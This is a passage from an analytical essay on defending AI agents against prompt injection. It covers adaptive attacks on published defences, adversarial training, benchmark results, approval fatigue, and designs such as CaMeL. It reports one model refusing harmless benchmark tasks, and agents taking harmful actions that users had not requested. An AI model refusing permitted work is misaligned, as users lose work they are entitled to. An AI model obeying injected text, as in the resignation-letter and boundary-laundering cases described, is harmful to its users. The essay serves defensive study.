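In static tests, attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The figures in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different tests. MELON's figure also depends on what the attacker knows. The automated attacker succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any information about MELON's design and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of it.

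Many of the texts that got past the detectors did not look harmful. A detector could have blocked them only by also blocking much more ordinary text, the same trade-off spam filters face. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

Human attackers did better than automated ones. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the people, since there were hundreds of them and only one program, but it is still a reason to doubt a developer whose only evidence comes from automated attacks.

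### What a generous budget leaves out

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power, because they were asking whether a defence can be broken at all. They do not accept a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. This is a sensible standard for anyone who claims a complete fix, but it is much less useful to a deployer because it does not distinguish an attack that costs £5 to develop from one that costs £50,000.

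The difference would matter to the criminal in the earlier invented example, who could make £4,000 from one reliable message. If finding that message cost more than £4,000, the campaign would lose money, even if a research team with a larger budget could break the defence every time.

The automated attackers also received unusually good feedback. Against detectors, they could see how confident the detector was that each attempt was an attack, whereas a criminal who emails a stranger's agent may learn only whether any money arrives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing report released with the model, adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that each further attempt raises the chance that somebody will notice.

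These obstacles are smaller for widely sold products. An attacker can buy the same agent the victim uses, practise on a private account and send the victim only the attacks that work. Some of the twelve defences are free to download, so an attacker can practise on those without anyone watching.

Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", since they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their experiments show that the near-zero scores are not evidence of robustness, but they don't show how well the defences protect against an attacker with less time and money.

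### Defences that learn the wrong lesson

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026) offers one explanation for the gap between the original scores and the later ones. In it, Li, Yu and colleagues gave only harmless text to two models already trained to resist injection. In one experiment, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, one after the other.

A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6 per cent of the questions that came first and 90 per cent of those that came second. Without the training, it refused 0.5 and 4 per cent respectively. With the training, its accuracy on the second question fell from 62 to 5 per cent. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign, a related method, refused about 1 per cent of first questions and 90 per cent of second ones.

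In much of the training data, the attack is an extra task near the end of the text. A model can therefore score well by treating late text as suspect, without learning to tell who wrote it. Li and colleagues found similar shortcuts based on vocabulary and subject. Adding a single word that often occurs in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50 per cent, and accuracy fell by up to 40 per cent on subjects missing from the training data.

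A model that relies on such cues will also miss attacks that lack them. This reliance would explain why Meta-SecAlign stopped 98 per cent of familiar attacks but almost no new ones. The experiments measured mistakes on harmless text, though, so they don't prove that the adaptive attacks succeeded this way. The reliance on cues also resembles the earlier finding that a model trained to separate roles had learned to favour whatever text was nearest the beginning. Llama 3 and Mistral are old models, and newer training may avoid these particular shortcuts.

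False alarms are a particular problem for agents. A chatbot can refuse a jailbreak, because the user's request is the attack. An agent that finds a planted instruction in an email still has to read the rest of the email and finish the user's task. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to copy correct behaviour on attacks that had succeeded. With no attack present, the model completed 40 per cent of ordinary tasks before the training and only about 16 per cent afterwards, a loss that the attack success rate does not measure.

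### Training on stronger attacks

If a model learns shortcuts from weak practice attacks, developers can try stronger ones. In adversarial training, a program searches for inputs that defeat the current model, the developer trains the model on those inputs, and the program then attacks the retrained model. Nasr and colleagues report that, with image classifiers, only training that kept generating attacks in this way produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

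This takes a lot of computation with language models, because a program has to search through wordings instead of slightly adjusting the colours in a picture. Chen and colleagues did it by testing many candidates at once and keeping the best of 240 for each training example.

They also changed what the model learns to imitate. Training normally penalises a model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. But on a document with a planted instruction, the earlier behaviour is exactly what the developer wants to remove. Chen and colleagues imagined an ideal model that handles clean documents as the undefended model does and treats a document with a planted instruction as if the instruction were absent. In symbols,

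P_ideal(answer | injected document) = P_undefended(answer | clean document).

Nobody has the ideal model, but the developer has everything on the right-hand side. Training starts from the undefended model, and the clean document is the original, before the developer planted the instruction in it. The developer can therefore calculate how the ideal model would respond to each training example and use that as the standard.

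The researchers applied both changes to Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download. They then used the attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with up to 800 attempts at each task. The attack succeeded on 8.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 78.8 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. The worst result from three adaptive attacks was 13.3 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. The model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability.

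Suppose an attacker leaves a task after the first success or after 800 failures. These results suggest that each success against the new model would then take about 8,300 to 9,100 attempts, including failures, compared with about 220 to 1,000 against Meta-SecAlign. If an attempt costs the same against either model, each success against the new model costs at least eight times as much. That could be enough to end a bulk campaign, unless the attacker can use one success against thousands of people.

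The result has limits. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent knows which text to trust, which is easy with a CV but harder with a forwarded email from a colleague. Their main tests exclude attacks that use the model's internal workings, although they have released the model for anyone to inspect. They argue that such attacks produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch, and they report some improvement against two of them. The training attacks and the strongest test attack also belong to the same broad family, in which a language model keeps rewriting its attempts, so a different kind of attacker might do better.

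### OpenAI's cycle of attack and retraining

Developers of commercial agents now use adversarial training continually. OpenAI described its version in December 2025, when it released an update to the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The company had trained a language model to attack the agent. This attacker writes a prompt injection, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses that record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before it produces a final version. OpenAI then uses the attacker's successes and failures to train it further.

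When the attacker finds a new type of injection that works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and sends the new version to users. The company also uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and can feed attacks by real criminals into the same process. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email the attacker had planted made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

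OpenAI can spend more on computing than most outside attackers, and it can read the agent's reasoning, which it does not show to the public. It reports that its attacker discovered strategies that had not appeared in its own human testing or in outside reports. But the company gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer users became.

OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and says it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. It also advises people to keep the agent logged out of accounts that a task does not require, which limits what the agent can access even when an injection succeeds.

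In July 2026 OpenAI announced a stronger attacker, a model trained through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with one another (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI built it partly because human testing could not keep up with its models, and partly because those models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests.

### When thousands of attacks are one attack

A developer who trains an agent this way can truthfully advertise that it has faced thousands of successful attacks, but *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests asking how many of them were the same attack.

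The suggestion comes from an experiment by He and colleagues, published in November 2026. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked much stronger against Qwen3-4B, a small model. It broke 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33 per cent and collected 4,282. They repeated this with a Llama model, then trained each model on each collection. They used both reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and copying, in which the agent imitates correct behaviour. Finally, they attacked the trained models in three ways they had not used in training.

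The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's larger collection | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama, copying | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen, copying | 5 | 6 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three cases out of four, but only the first difference is large, and the others are only one or two tasks. As Zorz notes, the researchers also picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The experiment is good evidence that collecting more attacks does not always improve a defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

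He and colleagues suspected that the attackers were repeating themselves. Both tools encouraged variety but measured it by differences in wording, so an attacker could pass by rephrasing the same trick. The researchers therefore had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. They scored each set from 0 to 1 on how well it explained attacks from another source. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off early at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell even as it kept adding attacks.

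Their own attacker, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a strategy new to the collection. Its score reached about 0.6. In tests of three models trained on its attacks, persistent attackers hijacked at most 4 of the 40 tasks. The Qwen model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before the training, so it had not become safer by giving up whenever a document looked suspicious.

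Nobody has published a similar measurement for OpenAI's attacker. The company reports new strategies, so the attacker may well be more inventive than the two older tools, but we can't tell from the number of attacks it has found.

### Falling scores on the Gray Swan benchmark

By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using the Gray Swan benchmark on which attacks on Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 63 per cent of cases within a hundred attempts. Anthropic says several successive Claude models had scored at or near the maximum, so the test could no longer show whether a new model was better than the last.

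Gray Swan built a replacement benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government AI testing institutes. Contestants looked for prompt injections that worked in 28 new scenarios. A successful injection had to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. The final benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

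Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of cases on a single attempt and in 5.5 per cent within 15 attempts. For Opus 5 the figures were 0.2 and 2.0 per cent. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark did best, with 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0 per cent, barely below its predecessor's 20.8 per cent, so progress has been uneven across the industry. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models as the public gets them, which if anything favoured the rivals.

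Later Claude models continued the trend. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to that point on the same benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The benchmark's attacks date from early 2026 and don't change when a new model arrives. Anthropic warns, citing Nasr and colleagues, that fixed collections of attacks "can provide a false sense of security", so it also publishes tests in which the attacker learns from experience. This table compares four Anthropic models on the Gray Swan benchmark and two of those tests, with extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off.

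| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Coding scenarios breached within 200 attempts | Browser scenarios breached within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every column. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test.

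But the benchmark is a poor guide to the other results. Mythos 5's rate on the benchmark was less than half of Sonnet 5's, so someone choosing a browser agent by that score would have picked Mythos 5. Yet attackers breached Mythos 5 in 71 browser scenarios and Sonnet 5 in nine.

Even the coding test was only partly adaptive. Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, then used what it had learned to attack the newer ones. An attacker that practised against Opus 5 itself might breach more than 13 scenarios.

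Low attack success rates can also be short-lived. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. By July, attackers could breach the newer Opus 4.8 in more than half of the coding scenarios. The change may be due to the scenarios, the attacker or the model, but the perfect score in February did not predict how Anthropic's next models would fare in July.

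### What the falling rates measure

Nobody can calculate what share of all possible attacks a model now resists, because an endless set has no total to divide by. The 2.0 per cent figure for Opus 5 measures how a particular collection of attacks performed in 28 scenarios, so it does not mean that 98 per cent of prompt injection has been eliminated.

Still, some of the evidence suggests that a capable attacker now has to search harder for an attack that works. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in browser environments that had not been used to train it. The SecPO model resisted several kinds of persistent attacker, and by the estimate above each success took at least eight times as many attempts as before. These gains are too broad to come from memorising a list of attacks.

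Other evidence suggests that progress is confined to what developers test. If models were simply getting better at telling instructions from data, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on the others, but Mythos 5 did not. The models reached the top of the older benchmark within months, but attackers could still breach their successors on other tests. For most of the twelve defences, the designers had also reported attack success rates near zero.

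Models have probably become much better at resisting known attacks and their close relatives, so an opportunist who copies an attack from the internet is less likely to succeed than a year ago. A skilled attacker who can practise on the product probably needs longer to find an attack that works, but no result so far shows that such attackers can no longer find one. Deployers whose agents could lose a great deal in one attack should plan for skilled attackers.

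Better evidence would come from letting skilled people attack each new model directly, with full details of its defences, and recording how much time and money they spend before they first succeed. If the time and money needed kept rising from one model to the next, on tasks the developer had not chosen, that would show attacks were getting harder to find. Anthropic had previously published results from live contests in which people attacked its latest model, but it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it released the model.

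## Do people take more risks when they have a partial defence?

Halving the attack success rate halves customers' losses only if they keep using the product as before. Users who trust a defence may read less carefully. Their organisation may give its agent more access or spend less on fixing the underlying weakness. These changes can happen independently, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

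### The argument from car safety

*The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), by the economist Sam Peltzman, makes the best-known argument that people take more risks when they are partly protected. American rules required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices, which engineering studies credited with preventing many deaths. Peltzman reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to drive carefully. Economists call this effect risk compensation. He concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths overall, and some of his data suggested that they had saved people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

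Later studies have often found little compensation or none. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belt use reduced deaths in the United States, with no significant sign that it encouraged careless driving. A 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found little to no support for the idea that bicycle helmets lead to riskier cycling.

People have to take much more risk to cancel the benefit of a strong defence. A system's expected loss is n × p × h, where n is the number of attacks, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. A defence that stops a share e of otherwise successful attacks reduces p to p(1 − e). The owner loses the whole benefit only if n × h grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e). That factor is 2 for a defence that stops half of these attacks and 100 for one that stops 99 per cent.

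The research on seat belts and helmets offers only limited reassurance about software, because the owner of an AI agent can increase the possible harm far more than most drivers can. Changing one setting can increase it a hundredfold, for example by letting an assistant that issues £10 vouchers refund £1,000 purchases.

### Paying people to run an unknown program

Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) tested how much people must be paid to ignore security advice in *It's All About The Benjamins*. They used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and offered workers between one cent and a dollar to download a program and run it for an hour. The offer rose each week for five weeks. Workers clicked through a consent form for a research study, but they could not know whether the study was genuine or the program harmless. Of those who viewed the task, 22 per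 cent ran the program for one cent and 43 per cent for a dollar.

The program ran a timer and sent the researchers a list of the other programs running on the computer. Of the 965 people who ran it, 766 appeared to have security software, and 17.6 per cent of these had malware, compared with 11.6 per cent of the 199 without security software. Christin and colleagues suggest that people with security software may "blindly trust" it and take more risks, as Peltzman's theory predicts.

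Other explanations also fit these figures. Some people install security software because they already have an infection. The researchers also identified programs only by name, and think some of the apparent security software was probably malware. Anyone with such a program would have counted as protected but was probably more likely than average to have other malware. Microsoft's far larger comparison, described earlier, instead found many more infections on unprotected computers.

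The sample also left out everyone who had refused to run the program, so it can't show whether security software made people more willing to run it. An experiment could test this by giving security software to a randomly chosen group of participants and then making every participant the same offer.

Many participants seem to have known that they were taking a risk. People who received 50 cents or a dollar rated programs from Mechanical Turk as more dangerous (2.92 on a five-point scale) than people who received ten cents or less did (2.43). The better-paid group also had more up-to-date computers. Christin and colleagues think owners of well-maintained computers may have felt a "false security". But people who ran a program they considered dangerous may simply have wanted the money.

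The clearest sign of false confidence came from the workers' online forums. Users there judged the task legitimate, partly because their antivirus software had not flagged the program. This was weak evidence because antivirus software often misses new malware. The researchers do not report how many people reasoned this way.

### Missing attacks because they are rare

A filter can make people worse at spotting attacks even if it doesn't change how safe they think they are. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave each participant 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. The researchers describe a "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at catching the attacks that get through as automation removes more of the others.

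The researchers set the attack rate, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of computers that people had set up themselves. But they varied how rare the attacks were, not whether participants had a filter or trusted one. The experiment was also small, with 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), and anyone at the lowest rate received only three attacks.

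The effect is well established in other work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. Radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible despite their training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only short bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

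A filter can still help even if this effect is large. Suppose an employee receives 8,000 harmless emails and 2,000 attacks, and misses 10 per cent of the attacks, so 200 succeed. A filter removes all but 81 attacks, which are now 1 per cent of the mail. If the employee now misses 40 per cent of attacks, 32 succeed. That is far fewer than 200, but four times the eight that the firm would expect if it assumed the employee was as alert as before.

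*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on the related problem of people who supervise an automated system failing to monitor it properly. This complacency occurs when other tasks compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Shifting some attention away from the system is sensible, because people use automation to free themselves for other work. The shift becomes dangerous when an organisation still counts on the supervisor to catch the system's mistakes.

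### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. The user was supposed to catch the model's mistakes and any injected instructions it had not resisted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

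A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

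The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer who could lose a real database. People who approve everything may also get through more requests, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect who was still being tested after 50 requests.

Many real users had stopped checking altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about a type of command. About half had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. This is weak evidence of false confidence, because people may know that the requests protect them but find them too annoying to keep.

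### More freedom for the agent

In auto mode, a separate model decides whether to allow or block risky commands, so the user rarely has to. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 per cent. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours without supervision. At team and enterprise customers that have adopted it, people who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. The robotics company Nuro uses it for research agents that work overnight.

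So this partial defence does lead people to give agents more freedom. Whether that makes people less safe depends on how well they were checking the agents before.

| Who checks the commands | Dangerous commands allowed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 |
| Average tester | 864 |
| Auto mode | 110 |
| Very careful programmer (invented) | 50 |

If a user as inattentive as the average tester switched to auto mode, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. A 25 per cent increase in the agent's work is unlikely to raise the number of attempts that much. But a careful programmer would be worse off in auto mode even if the agent did no extra work. Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. In tests at that time, auto mode missed 17 per cent of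 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, as the company recommends for important changes to live systems. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often either mode led to harm overall.

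It is plausible that buying a guardrail leads organisations to connect their agents to more databases, mailboxes or bank accounts, but Anthropic's data don't show whether it does. A survey could record each agent's access before and after the purchase. To identify false confidence, it would also have to ask what the organisation believed about the risk.

The evidence that partial defences take money from repair is also weak. The WhiteHat survey described earlier could not show whether web application firewalls delayed repairs. It did find that spending on compliance often left no money for better measures, but that can happen without false confidence.

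### When nothing goes wrong

An organisation can also gradually accept more risk without ever deciding that its system is safe. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger compares AI companies to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had known for years about a faulty seal, and data showed that cold made the problem worse. But earlier flights had succeeded, so NASA came to treat the fault as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

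Rehberger argues that the same thing happens when companies let unreliable models take consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so "temporary" shortcuts become normal and people stop checking. Organisations then "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He adds that competition and the desire to save money also encourage this.

Understanding the danger doesn't necessarily prevent normalisation of deviance. In a review of the year in AI, Willison (2025) admits to running coding agents without confirmation "all the time" despite being well aware of the risks, because nothing bad has happened yet. Willison had no false belief about a defence, so normalisation of deviance can occur without false confidence.

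A record without breaches is weak evidence of safety if few people have attacked. If an attacker targets a firm's agent once in every thousand runs on average, and every attack succeeds, the firm still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand runs without a breach. Every shuttle launch put the seals under strain, but a run with no attacker does not test an agent's resistance to attack.

A partial defence can lengthen the time before the first breach. Suppose a firm's agent faces one attack a month, and each has an even chance of succeeding without a filter. The first breach will probably come within a few months, perhaps while the agent still has little access. With a filter that stops 99 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded, the firm has a 74 per cent chance of going five years without a breach. If the firm gives the agent more access every year because nothing has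 happened, the first breach may be far more damaging. The harm from each breach would still have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the filter's benefit.

Rehberger's argument is hard to test because a system that has had no incidents may be safe or just lucky. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security that year, but admitted to having made similar predictions every six months, none of which had come true. A long quiet period across millions of users, with criminals looking for opportunities, would be some evidence that the risk is lower than Willison feared. One firm's quiet year is much weaker evidence, especially if the firm then gives its agent access to something worth stealing.

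### The cost of withholding a defence

If vendors withheld partial defences, they would avoid encouraging false confidence but leave customers exposed to attacks that the defences could have stopped. For someone who already runs an agent with no checks, auto mode is an immediate improvement. Willison accepted in August 2026 that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but wanted more independent evidence that it stopped prompt injection. Later that month, Rehberger reported an attack that got past it 80 per cent of the time.

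A visible defence might also make people more careful. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one command in about 10 per cent of sessions over several months. Each block could remind an employee that the agent sometimes attempts things it shouldn't, while someone who has turned off all checks gets no such reminder. But Anthropic does not report whether Gusto's employees became more careful, and people often ignore warnings. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, a random half of the downloads triggered a prompt in newer versions of Windows about whether to give the program full control of the computer. Christin and colleagues found that this had no observable effect on how many people ran the program.

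The case for withholding a defence is strongest when having the defence would lead someone to take a risk they would otherwise refuse altogether. If the investment company in the earlier example switched on its payment agent only because it had bought a filter, it would face a risk of bankruptcy that it would otherwise have avoided.

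## What can a deployer guarantee when the model itself can be fooled?

The investment company could limit what a fooled payment agent can do by holding large payments for an employee to check, though the agent would be no harder to fool. Such a hold is a structural safeguard, meaning a limit that ordinary software outside the model enforces, whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do.

David C advises deployers to rely more on such safeguards than on keeping hostile text away from the model. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A deployer should therefore plan for an attacker who sometimes controls the model. The worst case is whatever that attacker could do with direct access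 to the model's tools.

David C also recommends a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A firm that would not let job applicants search its personnel files should not let a model search them while it reads an applicant's CV. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not be a good use of a language model.

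The NCSC has kept to this position. In August 2026 it told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Isolating an agent from the rest of the computer does not by itself stop prompt injection attacks. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an agent running in a sealed compartment that an operating-system kernel enforces. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. While the agent could still call every function, attacks succeeded in 48 per cent of 249 cases inside the compartment and 52 per cent outside it. Isolation made little difference because the attacks needed only the functions the agent already had.

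### Sending Bob a document

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents a system called CaMeL that limits those functions task by task. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with one of the paper's examples. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker has added a line to those notes.

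1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and records where they came from.
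3. A second model, the reader, extracts the name and the address. It has no tools. The planted line fools it into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the notes. The label follows the address wherever the program uses it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the deployer's policy, which allows a message only to a trusted recipient. The attacker's address is unknown, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

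Willison had proposed the separate planner and reader in 2023, but without the tracking or the policy check. That design would have sent the document to the attacker, because the plan was always to send one document to one address, and the attack doesn't alter it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee precisely. The agent can take only the steps in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, and every use of a tool must satisfy the deployer's policies. If the plan contains alternatives, untrusted text can influence which one the agent follows, but it can't add a new step. For an attacker who controls the meeting notes, the consequences are:

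| Attacker's aim | Outcome if CaMeL works as designed |
|---|---|
| Delete the user's files | Impossible, because the plan has no such step |
| Send the document to an outsider | Blocked or referred to the user, if the policy checks recipients |
| Send Bob a confidential document instead | Blocked only if the policy also checks who may read each document |
| Mislead the user about what happened at the meeting | Possible whenever the user asks for a summary |

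CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text goes straight to the planner.

### The cost in completed tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with no attacks. With CaMeL's policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 18 with each model. The policies made many tasks impossible because those tasks required the agent to act on information from an untrusted source.

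No attack succeeded in any run that finished with the policies on. Without them, attacks succeeded in one of 240 runs using GPT-5.2 and four of 382 using MiMo-v2.5. The policies prevented a few successful attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

The benchmark understates the policies' value, which makes this trade-off look worse than it is. In about two-thirds of its task-and-attack pairings, the attacker needs a tool that would never appear in the plan, so the separate planner usually stops the attack without the policies. A real attacker who knew the policies were off would concentrate on the other third.

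### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with a coordinator that delegates to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system.

In one demonstration, a user asks a coordinator agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent queries the applicant database and another sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The planners of the database agent and the coordinator never see this instruction. But the coordinator's program pastes the summary, which contains it, into a request to the messaging agent, which treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent's planner then reads the planted text and adds a step that emails the data to the outside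 address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can use what they read when they write requests to each other. Under these conditions, some user request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan.

The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it can use but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. For example, the coordinator can give the instruction "send this summary to Julie", but it passes the summary separately as a value.

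The researchers tested five models on 949 attack cases each. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with Multi-CaMeL. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because the test was static and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The better evidence is that every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, which Multi-CaMeL rules out by design.

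The researchers also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed with no attack present:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% |

The two older models lost about two-thirds of their completed tasks, while the stronger ones lost far less. Fable 5's figures exclude 52 of the 97 tasks because it refused them. Those tasks were harmless, but perhaps it associated the benchmark with attacks. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Fable 5 fell from 88 to 68 per cent, so even a strong model can lose a good deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran every test without data policies. Judging by the banking results, a deployer who added them would lose more tasks.

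### Simpler designs

A deployer with a narrow task may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

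| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a user can still request any listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the details, such as the wording of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
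| Dual LLM | The planner has tools but never sees untrusted text, and the reader has no tools | Corrupt whatever the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the initial request but not the reply |

The recruiter's program could use map-reduce, with a separate model scoring each CV out of ten. A hostile CV could then raise its own score, but it could not lower a rival's or make the program open a personnel file. This design limits the damage to one undeserved interview, but it does not make that interview any less likely, because the candidate with the hidden line only wanted a higher score.

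Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
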